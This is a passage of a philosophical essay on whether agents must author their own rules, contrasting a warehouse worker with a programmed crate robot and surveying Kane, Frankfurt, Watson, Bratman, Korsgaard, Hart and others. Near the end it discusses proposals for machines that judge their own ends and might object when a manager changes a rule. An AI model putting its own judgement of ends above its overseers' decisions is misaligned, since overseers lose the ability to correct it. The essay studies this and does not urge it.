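The student's distress supports Taylor. He is torn because his mother's despair and his brother's death already matter to him, and he didn't choose which dilemma would distress him. If his own decision gave them their importance, he could end his distress by deciding that one of them had none. In that case, he could also just as easily have agonised over whether to join the Free French or rearrange his bookshelves.

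The painter doesn't help Sartre much either. She has no rule for the picture, but she can see that a particular blue is wrong, and she had that taste before she began painting. Taylor thinks people cannot do without some framework of "strong evaluations", which distinguish what is worth wanting from what they merely happen to want. *Human agents as strong evaluators* (2008) explains that, in his view, someone without such a framework would be in what he calls an identity crisis. Losing all one's inherited standards would make it harder to decide anything.

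Klemick tries to rescue complete self-creation by weakening it. In the weaker version, a "bare self" without any particular desires or attachments still recognises whatever moral reasons bind every rational being, and can use them to choose. But if it decided to marry, it would have to pick a partner by working out who would benefit most from its loyalty, which is a poor reason to marry anyone. It would have just as much trouble choosing a career, because no universal moral law requires a particular person to become a nurse. Klemick concludes that we are better off shaping ourselves gradually, from loves and commitments that we didn't choose.

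Sartre still has a point about the rules. The student could not find a ranking of his mother against his country in Christianity or Kant, so if he decides that personal devotion comes first, he settles something his upbringing left open. Taylor can agree, because he thinks that when people try to put into words what matters to them, they are trying to be faithful to a vague sense they already have, but the attempt also changes that sense. So the student may be the author of the ranking but not of his love for his mother.

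### Kane's self-forming actions

Kane (2009), in *Libertarianism*, makes the best attempt to stop the regress without a choice from nowhere. He accepts much of the reasoning behind Strawson's argument. He says that to be ultimately responsible for an action, a person must be responsible for anything that is a sufficient reason, cause or motive for it. If her character fully explains what she did, she must be at least partly responsible for that character through her earlier actions. He also accepts that this requirement would lead to an infinite regress if every action had a sufficient cause or motive. He concludes that free will requires some actions that have neither, which he calls "self-forming actions".

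Most free actions needn't be like this. The worker may now leave a leaking crate without hesitating, and her character may make it impossible for her to do anything else. On Kane's account, she still acts of her own free will if she helped to form that character on earlier occasions when she could have chosen either way.

Kane's main example is a businesswoman on her way to an important meeting who sees an assault in an alley. She feels morally obliged to stop and get help, but she also wants to walk on for the sake of her career. Kane suggests that such conflicts make the brain sensitive to tiny undetermined events in its neurons. Two networks of neurons, one for each motive, interfere with each other, and she makes her choice when one reaches a threshold despite the noise from the other. She is trying to do both, so whichever she does, she does it for a reason she endorses at the time.

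The usual objection is that the outcome of an undetermined choice is a matter of luck. Two businesswomen could have exactly the same past, thoughts and feelings up to the moment of choice, yet one stops and the other walks on. Nothing about either woman explains the difference, so it is hard to see why one deserves credit for it. Strawson asks much the same question about anyone whose undetermined efforts happen to improve their character.

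Kane answers with cases in which chance doesn't excuse anyone. In one, a husband quarrelling with his wife brings his arm down on her favourite glass table and breaks it. Even if undetermined events in his nerves could have weakened the blow, it would be a poor excuse to say that chance broke the table. In another, three assassins have unsteady arms that give them a 50, 80 and 100 per cent chance of hitting a prime minister. If all three succeed, they are equally guilty. Kane concludes that people can be responsible for succeeding at what they were trying to do even if they might have failed.

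Kane is right about the assassins, but each had already decided to kill someone, and chance affected only whether he succeeded. In the alley, chance affects which of her aims the woman acts on. Kane recognises this difference, so he describes her as trying to do both. That makes either action hers in a reasonable sense, but it doesn't explain why she acted on one motive rather than the other, which is what we wanted to know when we asked whether she had made herself a kinder person.

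Philosophers still disagree about whether the luck objection succeeds. Mansur (2019) argues in *On Robert Kane's Account of Self-Forming Actions* that people perform self-forming actions by chance and so are not ultimately responsible for them. Fiorello (2025) tries to undercut the objection by developing Kane's theory alongside a narrative view of personal identity.

The woman in Kane's example already had both her conscience and her ambition before she reached the alley. *Can Self-Forming Actions Dispel Worries about Luck?* (2017) reports that Kane holds her responsible for both if she endorsed them in earlier self-forming actions, and argues that this appeal to the past is unsatisfactory. One difficulty is that there must have been a first such action. A small child who hesitates between sharing a cake and eating it all has two motives, and no earlier self-forming action gave her either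 of them.

Kane claims only that people originate "at least some" of their ends, so his theory, if it works, shows that partial authorship can be deep. The role it gives to chance doesn't by itself separate people from machines, since a robot could have two goals and noisy circuits. But if that robot were otherwise as simple as the crate robot, it couldn't endorse either goal for a reason.

### Is upbringing a kind of programming?

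People who reply to the argument from authorship by pointing to genes and upbringing often go further and say that parents program their children. We sometimes talk as if this were true, mostly when someone turns out badly. Metanexus' *Free Will* describes the trial of a young man who beat someone to death during a robbery. Spectators are angry with him at first, but then they hear for days about the neglect and abuse that formed his character. It is natural to wonder who made him like this, as we would with a dangerous robot. We seldom ask who made a considerate worker the way she is, although her parents had just as much to do with it.

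A child resembles a programmed machine in that others supply her earliest criteria. A two-year-old can't weigh the case for a rule against biting people because she has no standards by which to judge it, and her parents enforce it whether she agrees or not. They may also have planned for her to become a certain sort of person. She couldn't have put off her upbringing until she was old enough to choose it, because, as Taylor says in another work that Klemick cites, nobody becomes a person without first learning a language from others. Hakli and Mäkelä's robot likewise needs a built-in goal to get started.

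Later teaching is often different. *The Problem of Self-Creation* argues that parents, teachers and lovers can profoundly affect what someone values, but typically only if she takes part. They "assist, rather than substitute for" what she does herself. For example, a music teacher can play a recording and point out what to listen for, but the pupil has to listen for it herself.

Suppose the worker's mother taught her always to finish what she started. At nine, the girl asked whether this included a fight in the playground. Her mother thought about it and admitted that it didn't. The girl had understood enough of the reason for the rule to find a case where it shouldn't apply. The crate robot's leak clause took effect when the programmer typed it in, without any such conversation between them.

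A learner who is taught a rule in a way that invites criticism may reject it because she finds something wrong with it, whereas an installed rule takes effect however foolish it is, unless there is a technical fault. This difference gives the learner a share in writing the criteria she ends up with.

Strawson could reply that the girl also got her sense of what counts as a good objection from her mother, a teacher, or an inherited talent for argument. That is true, and it means that even open-minded teaching can't give a child complete authorship of her criteria. But the girl still contributed something, because her mother had not thought of the playground until the girl mentioned it.

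But this difference between teaching and installing isn't the same as the difference between people and machines. Some parents punish every question, and a frightened child may take on their rules with no more understanding than the crate robot has. Other parents explain some rules and simply enforce others, so upbringing can be more or less like programming. And nothing about being a machine obviously prevents a robot from testing a proposed rule against cases and rejecting it for a good reason, although the crate robot can't.

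If premise 1 required agents to write all of their own criteria, it would exclude every human being. Writing all of them therefore cannot be what separates the worker from the robot, but writing some of them still might be. The worker's concerns came largely from other people, but she used them to write a clause that none of those people had given her, whereas the crate robot contributed nothing to its criteria.

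## What adopting a rule involves

Suppose the warehouse takes on a recruit. On her first morning the manager tells her not to load leaking crates and describes what one of them did to a colleague's arm. She thinks about it, agrees, and leaves leaking crates alone from then on. The warehouse also buys a second robot, which keeps records of damaged cargo, finds that leaks predict most of the damage, and adds the leak clause to its own program. There are now four ways of having the same exception:

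| | Received the exception | Worked out the exception |
|---|---|---|
| Person | The recruit, who accepted it from her manager | The worker, who adopted it after a colleague's burn |
| Robot | The crate robot, whose programmer typed it in | The record-keeping robot, which derived it from its own damage records |

The recruit's agreement with her manager seems to matter more to her agency than who thought of the rule first. She knows why she leaves a leaking crate and would defend the decision if a driver complained. If agency depended on inventing one's criteria, the worker and the record-keeping robot would be agents and the recruit and the crate robot would not, a division hardly anyone would accept.

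Agreeing with a rule involves more than complying with it. Another employee might hear the same story, think the rule fussy, and obey it only because the manager could dismiss him. If the manager dropped the rule to save time, this employee would load the next leaking crate at once, while the recruit might object.

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* points out, everyone is subject to influences they never authorised, so theories of autonomy try to explain which of these undermine self-government and which merely play a part in it. Several do this by describing what a person does with a motive once she has it. If their conditions are functional, meaning they concern only what a state does within a system and not what the system is made of, a robot might also be able to adopt a rule.

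### Frankfurt's hierarchy of desires

Frankfurt, in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, looks for the answer in desires about desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as load one more crate to earn a bonus. A second-order desire is a desire to have or not have a certain first-order desire. Someone can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who would like to feel his addicted patients' craving in order to understand them, but has no wish to take the drug. The important second-order desires are "second-order volitions", in which someone wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act. The recruit has one if the bonus tempts her but she wants her concern about injuries to be what moves her.

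Frankfurt calls a creature that has desires but no second-order volitions a "wanton". He counts animals, very young children and perhaps some adults as wantons. A wanton can be very good at working out how to get what it wants, but it doesn't care which of its desires prevails. So skill at planning would not make a robot a person in Frankfurt's sense.

Frankfurt compares three drug addicts whose craving is equally irresistible. The unwilling addict wants his desire to abstain to prevail, so he can truthfully say that the craving moves him against his will. The wanton addict may have the same two desires but doesn't care which one prevails. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would renew it if it faded. His will isn't free, since he would take the drug whatever he wanted, but Frankfurt thinks that he takes it of his own free will and may be responsible for doing so. On this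 view, someone can make a criterion her own even if she could never drop it, so a robot's inability to change its rule would not by itself prevent the rule from being the robot's own.

Frankfurt also supposes that another person deliberately caused the willing addict's addiction. Both could then be fully, though not solely, responsible for his taking the drug, like two people who turn on the same light at the same moment using different switches. In the argument from authorship, an action belongs to either the programmer or the robot, but Frankfurt's example suggests that it could belong to both.

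A machine could probably have something like a second-order volition. An engineer could give the record-keeping robot the goals of punctuality and avoiding damage, and a further goal that avoiding damage should govern its behaviour whenever the two conflict. But it would be strange if such simple programming made the robot a person.

An objection in Watson's *Free Agency* (1975) helps to explain why. Watson asks why somebody couldn't be a wanton about her second-order volitions. They are also desires, so adding them to a conflict creates more competing desires without giving any of them special authority. A third-order desire would have the same problem. Frankfurt had anticipated this regress and replied that a person can end it by identifying "decisively" with one of her desires, which leaves no further question to ask. Watson answers that this is arbitrary if it only means refusing to go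 any higher, and that if the commitment itself makes the desire her own, the hierarchy no longer explains why it is hers. Watson's argument is stronger, because a person can also refuse further questions out of stubbornness.

*Disputing Autonomy* (2008) distinguishes structural responses to the regress, such as Frankfurt's, from procedural ones, among which it includes Mele's.

Frankfurt's condition has a threshold, because a creature either has some second-order volitions or has none. Above the threshold there are degrees. Frankfurt says adults can be "more or less wanton", depending on how often they act on desires about which they have no second-order volition.

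### Watson on wanting and valuing

Watson thinks people deciding what to do are usually not thinking about their desires at all. When the recruit hears about the burn, she asks what she should do with a leaking crate, not which of her motives she would like to act on. Once she judges that the crate should stay where it is, she wants to leave it there. The judgement also leads her to form a second-order volition, which is that this desire should prevail over her desire for the bonus.

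This judgement expresses what she values, which may differ from what she wants. Watson describes a mother with a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath, and a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with his racket. Neither sees any good in doing it, not even a small good that other considerations outweigh. In Watson's terms, a person's valuational system is the set of considerations behind her judgements about what to do, all things considered. Her motivational system is whatever moves her to act. She is a free agent to the extent that she can act on her values.

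Upbringing can give us desires that we don't value. Someone who grew up believing that divorce is always wrong may still recoil from it after they stop seeing any reason to stay married. The worker whose mother taught her to finish what she started might feel guilty whenever she leaves a leaking crate on the loading bay, even though she thinks she is right to leave it. On Watson's account, it doesn't matter who first suggested the exception, so the recruit can value it as much as the worker does. The employee who obeys out of fear values his job rather than the rule.

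Watson uses decision theory to contrast two views of practical reason. Each possible outcome gets a number for how desirable it is. These numbers and the probabilities of the outcomes determine the expected desirability of each action, and a rational agent performs the action with the highest. On the view Watson associates with Hume, reason calculates the result but plays no part in setting the initial numbers. On the view he takes from Plato, reason also sets those numbers, by judging what is worth pursuing.

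A robot that maximises a utility function written by its programmer contributes only the calculation. The record-keeping robot contributes slightly more, because it has discovered that leaks lead to damage. But this is a discovery about means, and the programmer had already decided how bad damage was. To value safety in Watson's sense, the robot would have to judge for itself how much safety is worth.

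It is hard to tell whether a machine could value things in Watson's sense, since he admits that he finds it difficult to explain valuing non-trivially. He suggests that our values are the principles and ends that, in a cool and honest moment, we would say define a good and defensible life. A program could print a list of principles and defend them on request, but Watson gives no test for whether it thinks the life they describe is good, so it is unclear whether his condition is functional.

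Watson writes that human beings are "only more or less free agents, typically less", because appetite often defeats judgement. He thinks we normally see animals as having no valuational system at all, so on that view freedom has a threshold as well as degrees. A robot with a single goal would never feel torn, but that doesn't show which side of the threshold it is on. In Watson's comparison, God never feels torn either, because his judgement is his only source of motivation, and an animal's motivation also has a single source, its appetites and passions.

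### Bratman's plans and policies

The recruit can value a rule without adopting it. She might agree with her manager at nine o'clock and then reconsider the whole question every time a crate dripped. Michael Bratman, a philosopher of action, puts more weight on what happens after a decision. *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* (Bratman, 2017) argues that plans settle practical questions, raise further questions about means, and rule out options that don't fit. If the recruit plans to leave leaking crates behind, she has to find somewhere to put them, and she can't promise a driver that everything on the bay will be on his lorry.

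Some of an agent's policies may concern how much weight to give a consideration when she deliberates. She might decide, for example, that a bonus should count for nothing when somebody could get hurt. Her plans and policies are part of her practical standpoint, and she governs herself when this standpoint guides her conduct and is coherent enough to make clear where she stands. Bratman wants to explain self-government without "a little person in the head who is pulling the strings".

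This also offers a way out of the regress that Watson found in Frankfurt's theory. De Mello Ribeiro (2022), in *Bratman, Autonomy, and Self-Governance*, places Bratman in the same hierarchical tradition as Frankfurt, but emphasises the role of higher-order policies in agency over time, where they are subject to rational demands for consistency. The recruit's policy about bonuses would then represent her point of view because it organises her decisions from week to week, not because it stands above her other attitudes.

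Bratman applies his account to Sartre's student, who had to choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French. Suppose he decides to stay, then changes his mind and leaves, believing throughout that the two values can't be compared. Bratman grants that he governs himself at each moment, because each time he acts on something he values. But he governs himself less over time than if he had kept to his first decision. Changing one's mind doesn't always weaken self-government in this way. A law student who learns something new and switches from criminal law to tort law keeps her larger plan of getting a law degree, and refusing to switch might just be stubborn.

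Perhaps the student needn't stick to his first decision, since a plan may need to persist only while we think the reasons strongly favour it, and he never thought they did. Bratman replies by comparing one person's activity over time with two people's activity together. When two people carry a piano downstairs, each intends that they do it partly through the other's intention, and that their detailed plans fit together. Similarly, someone who prepares in the morning for an evening interview intends to carry out her strategy through the intention she will have that evening, and in the evening she intends to follow through on what she planned. Bratman thinks this resemblance helps explain why this kind of unity matters to us, though he doesn't believe that the one person is literally two agents.

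Planning, as Bratman describes it, is the easiest of these conditions for a machine to satisfy, because he describes plans by their functional roles. Delivery software can store a route, fill in the details later, reject options that conflict with it, and keep to it unless something important changes. The resulting self-government also comes in degrees, since plans can be more or less coherent and stable. But the software might do all this without adopting a rule in the way the recruit adopted hers. Bratman's *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2000) treats planning as one part of human agency, along with our capacity to reflect on our motivation and our understanding of ourselves as agents who persist over time. Unlike the software, which only applies its policy, the recruit can ask whether her policy about bonuses is a good one to have.

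### Kant and the paradox of self-legislation

Adopting a rule can also seem like passing a law for oneself, which is how many philosophers understand Kant's idea of autonomy. On this view, a law has authority over the worker because her own rational will enacted it. But suppose she makes a rule on Monday against loading leaking crates, and on Tuesday a lorry is about to leave without a crate that leaks. If the rule binds her only because she made it, she can repeal it and load the crate. If it binds her because leaks burn people, she already had that reason before she made the rule, and making it seems to have given the rule no further authority.

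Ordinary legislation doesn't always have this problem. A parliament that decides which side of the road people should drive on gives drivers a reason they didn't have before. The worker could likewise give herself a new reason by deciding always to stack empty pallets on the left. But there is a reason to avoid burning people even if nobody has enacted a rule against it.

Kleingeld and Willaschek (2019), in *Autonomy Without Paradox*, reject the widespread view that Kant thought we legislate the moral law, his most basic moral principle, for ourselves. If they are right, he never had to explain how a moral principle could bind the person who made it. But anyone who thinks that a criterion gets all its authority from the agent's having chosen it still has to explain how it can bind that agent.

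The philosopher Christine Korsgaard, who builds on Kant, tries to keep the idea of self-legislation by explaining why an agent needs laws. In her view, an animal can be conscious, but its attention stays on the world and it acts on its desires. Human beings can turn their attention to a desire and ask whether it is really a reason to act. While we reflect, the desire no longer settles what we do, so we need a reason before we can act. We find one by asking whether we could accept acting on that desire as a law. For Korsgaard, anyone trying to decide for a reason is already trying to pass this test, much as anyone adding up a bill is already trying to get the sum right, so the test isn't an order from some earlier authority.

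This is an attractive answer to half of the paradox. It explains why the worker can't make just anything a reason for herself, even though nobody else gives her laws. The principles of practical reason govern her because she is deciding what to do. But she didn't write those principles, so if Korsgaard is right, writing her own exception amounts to testing and accepting it. The recruit can do that just as well with a rule from her manager.

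*Universality and the Reflective Self* questions whether reflection has to lead to a decision. We can notice that we are mortal without having to decide whether to be mortal, so we need an explanation of why noticing a desire should be different. This matters especially for machines, because a robot might display a list of its current goals, with the strength of each, and then act on the strongest exactly as it would have done without the display. It would be monitoring its goals without questioning any of them. To meet Korsgaard's condition, it would have to be able to stop when it noticed a goal, and then act on that goal only if it found a sufficient reason to.

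That seems to be a functional requirement, although Korsgaard describes it in terms of consciousness. She also gives the clearest reason so far to believe in a difference in kind. She thinks that thoughtfulness, which varies from person to person, depends on a structure of mind that other animals lack. But children seem to gain the ability to question their wishes gradually. A child may be able to question her wish for another biscuit long before she can question her wish to please her father. If the structure develops gradually out of simpler abilities, a large enough increase in a shared capacity might remove the difference, just as enough heat turns ice into water.

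### Baker on intentions and the first person

When the recruit asks whether to let a desire move her, she thinks of it as *her* desire. Lynne Rudder Baker argued in 1981 that no machine can think about itself in this way. Berkich reconstructs her argument roughly as follows:

1. An original agent must be able to form intentions.
2. Forming intentions requires an irreducible first-person perspective.
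3. Machines necessarily lack such a perspective.
4. So no machine can be an original agent.

A first-person perspective is irreducible if no description of oneself can replace the thought "I". Oedipus can order a search for the killer of Laius without realising that he is the killer. Baker took her account of intention from Hector-Neri Castañeda, who held that to intend to do something is to be disposed to think, with endorsement, "I shall do it". She also believed that no amount of third-person information would compel a shift to first-person knowledge. She thought machines had only rules for transforming such information, so she concluded that they could not form intentions and therefore couldn't lie, make promises or even try to avoid mistakes.

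Berkich replies with Donald Davidson's simpler account of intention. On this account, someone leaves a crate intending to prevent a burn if she has a favourable attitude towards preventing burns, believes that leaving the crate will prevent one, and leaves it because of this attitude and belief. The attitude and belief must also cause the action in the right way. They don't in Davidson's example of a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of the man on his rope, and is so unnerved by the thought of letting go that he loosens his grip.

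The belief in Davidson's account is still partly about the person who has it, so Baker could say that it requires self-consciousness. Berkich answers that a system can have a belief about itself without thinking of itself as "I". A robot might represent the position of a certain machine in the aisle, which is in fact the robot, and use that information to steer its wheels. It would have to represent itself, but perhaps not be conscious of itself.

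He adds that a caveman chased by a sabre-toothed tiger has no time to think "I shall climb this tree" before climbing it. This example is less convincing than the comparison with other animals, which Baker later used herself. Castañeda's theory requires only a disposition to have the thought, and the caveman might have the thought as soon as he reached a branch.

In her later work, as Berkich describes it, Baker distinguished a rudimentary first-person perspective from a robust one. A dog that wants its bone and goes to where it buried it acts from its own point of view, though it has no concept of itself. Baker allowed that dogs and human infants have this rudimentary perspective and are minimal agents. The robust perspective, which requires a concept of oneself, belongs only to persons. She also came to deny that artefacts are inferior in their basic nature to natural objects.

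A robot might therefore have a rudimentary perspective, if that means representing the world from its own position and acting accordingly. But given Baker's distinction, the old argument can be made again about the robust perspective. A dog can want a bone without asking whether it should be the kind of dog that digs. To adopt a rule as the recruit does, an agent has to be able to think of it as a rule for *her* to follow, and this seems to require the robust perspective.

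Whether a machine could have that perspective depends on whether self-consciousness is functional, a question Berkich deliberately leaves aside. But he points out that Baker never explains precisely how a minimal agent becomes a moral one, although children do so without difficulty as they grow up. If they do it by gradually extending abilities they already have, there could be a threshold for having a robust perspective without a difference in kind between agents above and below it.

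### Acting for coherent reasons

Hooker and Kim (2019) apply this idea of reflective agency directly to machines. In *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, they criticise engineers for confusing autonomy with independence from human control. They define an action as behaviour that can be explained both causally, in terms of neurons or circuits, and by the agent's reasons. A hiccup has only a causal explanation, but holding one's breath to stop the hiccups can also be explained by a reason, even if the remedy doesn't work. So Hooker and Kim don't think that a causal explanation of a machine's behaviour prevents it from being an action.

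They then argue that only coherent reasons can explain an action, and that coherence has a moral side. Their generalisation principle requires an agent to be rational in believing that her reasons are consistent with everyone who has those reasons acting as she does. Someone who lies merely because deceiving people is convenient fails this test, because if everyone did the same, people would stop believing the lies and the liar's purpose would fail. The office workers who told the police that they didn't know where Anne Frank was could accept everyone with their reason doing the same, because even if the police stopped believing such answers, they still wouldn't learn where she was.

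The reason used to judge an action must also be the actual reason for it. Hooker and Kim imagine a self-driving ambulance with instructions to use its siren on certain non-emergency journeys between nine and ten in the morning, with a separate instruction for each start and destination. Each instruction covers so few journeys that other drivers would behave the same even if every ambulance followed it. But the real policy behind the instructions is to use the siren whenever it would save time. If every ambulance did that, drivers would ignore sirens, and using them would no longer save time.

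This requirement would exclude a robot that chose its action in some other way and then invented a respectable reason for it. Hooker and Kim regard the output of a robot's neural network as a cause of its actions, not a reason for them. To be autonomous, a machine would have to supply its own reasons, test whether they are coherent, and form rational beliefs about what would happen if others acted on them. It wouldn't need feelings or sympathy. Their condition is therefore functional, though they think meeting it would be extremely difficult and might be possible only in limited areas, such as driving. The crate robot fails because its programmer supplied the reason for the leak clause. The recruit could pass if her reason for following the clause is the danger of a burn.

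Hooker and Kim's stronger claim, that a truly autonomous agent cannot act unethically, is much harder to accept. A burglar who steals a watch because he owes someone money may be unable to want everyone in debt to do the same. Yet his debt still explains the burglary, and a detective might use it to find him. Hooker and Kim would have to treat the burglary as mere behaviour, like a hiccup. The burglar's reason may explain what he did without justifying it, so they need a further argument that a reason that fails as a justification also fails as an explanation.

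Most other theories of autonomy don't agree with them either. *Autonomy and Orthonomy* observes that contemporary accounts typically allow autonomous acts to be irrational or wrong, but argues that autonomy does depend on responsiveness to reasons. Responsiveness seems a better requirement than success. The burglar may be able to see why theft is wrong and change his plans accordingly, even if he doesn't this time. A given reason either passes the generalisation principle or doesn't, but an agent can respond to more or fewer of the reasons that apply to it.

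### Reasoning about ends

The record-keeping robot worked out a better way to avoid damage, but it never considered whether avoiding damage was worthwhile. In *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, Wright and Sparks (2023) say that designers should aim for machines that can reason about their ends as well as their means. They begin with the computer scientist Stuart Russell's criticism of what he calls the "standard model" of AI, in which people specify an objective and a machine optimises for it. His criticism is that people, like King Midas, may get exactly what they asked for and find that they had left something out.

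Russell proposes that machines should try to discover what people want while remaining uncertain about it. Such a machine would have a reason to ask for guidance and to let us switch it off. Wright and Sparks regard this as progress, because the machine has to work out which ends to pursue. But it would still adopt whatever ends it found people had, including pointless or harmful ones. They want a machine to be able to judge which ends there is good reason to adopt. They believe this would also explain why it should be uncertain about ends, and what kind of uncertainty it needs.

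In the warehouse, a machine of Russell's type might ask the manager whether she would want it to leave a leaking crate behind. It would resemble the employee who obeys the manager, except that it would be trying to learn her wishes rather than acting from fear. A machine of the type Wright and Sparks want could ask whether the manager was right. Like the recruit, it might accept her exception because of the burns, and object if she later dropped the exception to save time.

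Wright and Sparks do not recommend autonomy in Kant's sense, because they think machines may never be capable of the freedom it requires. Their own condition comes in degrees, since a machine could recognise good reasons in some matters but not others. The condition is also only partly functional. We could learn from a machine's workings that it revises its ends in response to certain considerations, but we would still have to decide whether those considerations were good reasons to do so.

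Designers would have to supply the first standards by which such a machine judged its ends. But the recruit also judged her manager's rule by a concern she had brought to the warehouse: she didn't want anyone to get burned.

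## Exceptions that the rule did not foresee

Once somebody writes an exception down, it becomes part of the rule. "Load every crate that is due, except crates that leak" and "load every crate that is due and dry" pick out the same crates, although the second has no exception in it. Both are fixed functions from situations to acts, like the table of four crates at the start of the comparison. A written exception can still look like a sign of judgement, because people usually make exceptions when they see that a rule would do harm.

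A programmer could keep adding exceptions for crates that are frozen, mislabelled or on fire. Ten yes-or-no features would give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, kinds of crate, and a longer table could cover them all. But a robot that looked up its actions in that table would have no more judgement than before.

This doesn't count against the robot either. If determinism is true, some far larger function maps the worker's brain and surroundings to what she does next. So an exception isn't evidence of agency, and we can't count it against someone's agency that a function describes what they do.

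Now a crate arrives that is due and dry, but hissing. The programmer never thought about noises, so the robot detects only that the crate is dry and loads it. The worker has no rule about hissing either, but she can ask what her exception was for. It was meant to stop people getting burned, and a hiss could mean that something inside is about to burst, so she leaves the crate alone.

### Correcting a rule and interpreting it

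In *Of equity*, a chapter of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle describes what the worker is doing. Every law is general, he says, but on some matters no general statement is right in every case. A sensible lawmaker lays down what holds for most cases, knowing that it won't hold for all. When the wording gives the wrong result, equity corrects it as the lawmaker would have if he had been present. Aristotle compares this to the lead ruler used in the Lesbian style of masonry, a ruler that bends to fit each stone.

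An agent can exercise equity in this sense without having written her own criteria. The recruit, who took her exception from the manager, can ask what he would have said about a hissing crate as easily as the worker can ask what she herself would have said. The recruit would be serving his purpose, but she would be making a decision he never made. His purpose may not even settle it. If he cared about burns, she should leave the crate, but if he only wanted to keep liquids off the lorry floor, she should load it.

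Aristotle also thought that equity takes a certain character, that of a person who accepts less than his due even when the law is on his side. The rule doesn't exclude the hissing crate, so the worker who leaves it might be giving up a bonus due for loading it, whereas the crate robot has nothing to give up.

In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1958) illustrates a different problem with a rule against taking a vehicle into a park. The rule plainly forbids cars, but it is unclear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart calls the clear cases the core of a word's meaning and the doubtful ones its penumbra. Logic can't settle a case in the penumbra, because it can only be applied once somebody has decided how to classify the case. That person has to take responsibility for a decision that neither the rule nor the facts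 dictate.

A hissing crate could require the worker either to interpret the rule or to correct it. If gas is escaping through a seam, she has to decide whether the crate counts as "leaking". If a sealed crate hisses because its contents are reacting, it clearly isn't leaking. In that case she understands the rule and has to correct it.

Hart describes a judge who avoids such decisions by picking out some features of a standard vehicle and treating them as the definition in every case. If the features are that it normally travels on land, can carry a person and can propel itself, the judge will ban an electric toy car and admit a bicycle, whatever the effect on the park. Hart says that choices this blind "would scarcely deserve the name of decisions". The crate robot works in much the same way, but uses a moisture sensor instead of a definition.

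This raises a difficulty for premise 4 of the argument from authorship, that the robot executes its programmer's decision. If Hart is right, the robot doesn't decide to load the hissing crate, but the programmer didn't consider that crate either. A defender could say that the programmer decided to load *everything* dry, including the hissing crate. In that sense, a council that bans vehicles has decided about vehicles that nobody has invented yet. A decision in that sense is enough to make the programmer answerable for a careless rule. But it means that the "decision" about the hissing crate is only a consequence of her words, perhaps one that would horrify her.

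Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, thought that Hart had conceded too little and that even the core of a rule depends on its purpose. *Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) discusses Fuller's example of a truck in perfect working order that serves as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but Fuller denied that anyone could tell whether the rule covered it without considering the rule's purpose. The warehouse equivalent is a crate that drips clean water from melting ice.

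Fuller's example shows that a case that seems clear can turn out not to be. It doesn't show that people consult a rule's purpose every time they apply it, and the worker probably leaves most leaking crates without thinking about burns. There can also be good reasons to follow the wording. As Hart points out, a judge may think it fairer to read a criminal statute as an ordinary person would, even if doing so has drawbacks. A manager might also forbid her staff to guess which chemicals are harmless. Someone who understood her reason would leave the dripping ice where it was, as the crate robot does.

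### Following a rule and fitting it

A stone rolling downhill conforms to the rule "always go down", but it isn't following that rule. Perhaps the crate robot likewise only conforms to the leak rule, while the worker follows it.

PhilPapers' *Rule-following* draws two conditions from Ludwig Wittgenstein's use of the word "rule". Having or grasping a rule can help produce and explain what somebody does, and what they do can agree or disagree with the rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* illustrates the second condition with the series 2, 4, 6, 8, 10. If the rule is "add 2", continuing with 12, 14, 16 is correct and continuing with 13, 19, 20 is incorrect.

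The stone fails the first condition, because no rule helps to move it. The robot seems to pass both. Its leak clause is part of the program that steers it, and it breaks the rule if dirt on the sensor makes it load a leaking crate. But Saul Kripke raised a difficulty about machines in 1982. Considered by itself, the robot leaves leaking crates when its sensor is clean and loads them when the sensor is dirty. We call the second result a malfunction because we know what the designer intended, so the standard for the robot's mistakes seems to be the designer's, not its own.

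It is also doubtful whether the worker has a standard of her own. *Meaning and Rule-Following* discusses Augustine's example of a man who is already walking and tries to show someone what walking is by walking faster. The learner might conclude that "walking" means hurrying. A rule for interpreting the demonstration wouldn't remove the problem, because people can misinterpret rules too. Wittgenstein imagined a pupil who has learned to add 2, reaches 1,000 and continues with 1,004 and 1,008, sure that he is going on in the same way. Nobody could follow a rule if each one needed another to interpret it.

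Wittgenstein answered that explanations come to an end and people simply act. He wrote that he follows a rule "blindly". According to David Bloor, a sociologist of science, such acts can still be wrong, because seeming right and being right are different, and correctness comes from agreement among the people who follow the rule. If so, the worker also depends on others for the standard that determines what counts as a mistake. The robot depends on its designer, while she depends on a community she belongs to. She and her colleagues can correct one another, but nobody asks the crate robot whether someone else made a mistake.

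The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars found a middle position between following a rule and accidentally fitting one. In *Some Reflections on Language Games* (1954) he considers the dance of a bee that has found flowers. The bee isn't thinking of the dance as a whole, but its turns and wiggles don't form one by accident, because natural selection favoured bees that moved in this pattern. Sellars thought people learn language in a similar way, before they can understand any rules about it.

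The crate robot is like the bee, since it leaves leaking crates *because* of a pattern that a programmer chose. The worker is often in the same position, as when she leaves a dripping crate while thinking about dinner. She follows her rule in the full sense when she checks her conduct against it, or when she stops at the hissing crate and wonders what to do. So the distinction separates the worker from the robot, but also some of her own acts from others. It would separate people from machines in general only if no machine could use a rule to assess its own options.

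### Implicit and explicit ethical agency

Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018), in *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, try to define such a machine mathematically, using two terms from Moor. An implicit ethical agent meets an expectation because it is unable to violate it, while an explicit one can assess its options ethically and might break a traffic rule to avoid a serious accident. They think machines will need this ability because the most important norms are vague and open-ended, and work only when those who apply them can reason for themselves.

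By "ethical" they mean only that an act meets a given set of expectations. They also want a definition that an outside observer can use, since the inner workings of many machines are too complex to inspect. Their notation can describe the hissing crate:

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | The options open to the machine | Load the crate, leave it, or move it to a fenced yard |
| β | The outside standard, meaning what people expect | Nobody should load a hissing crate |
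| α | The machine's own standard, or in practice its developer's | Whatever the robot uses to sort its options |
| x ∼β y, x ∼α y | The standard treats x and y as ethically equivalent | Leaving it and moving it are equally good |
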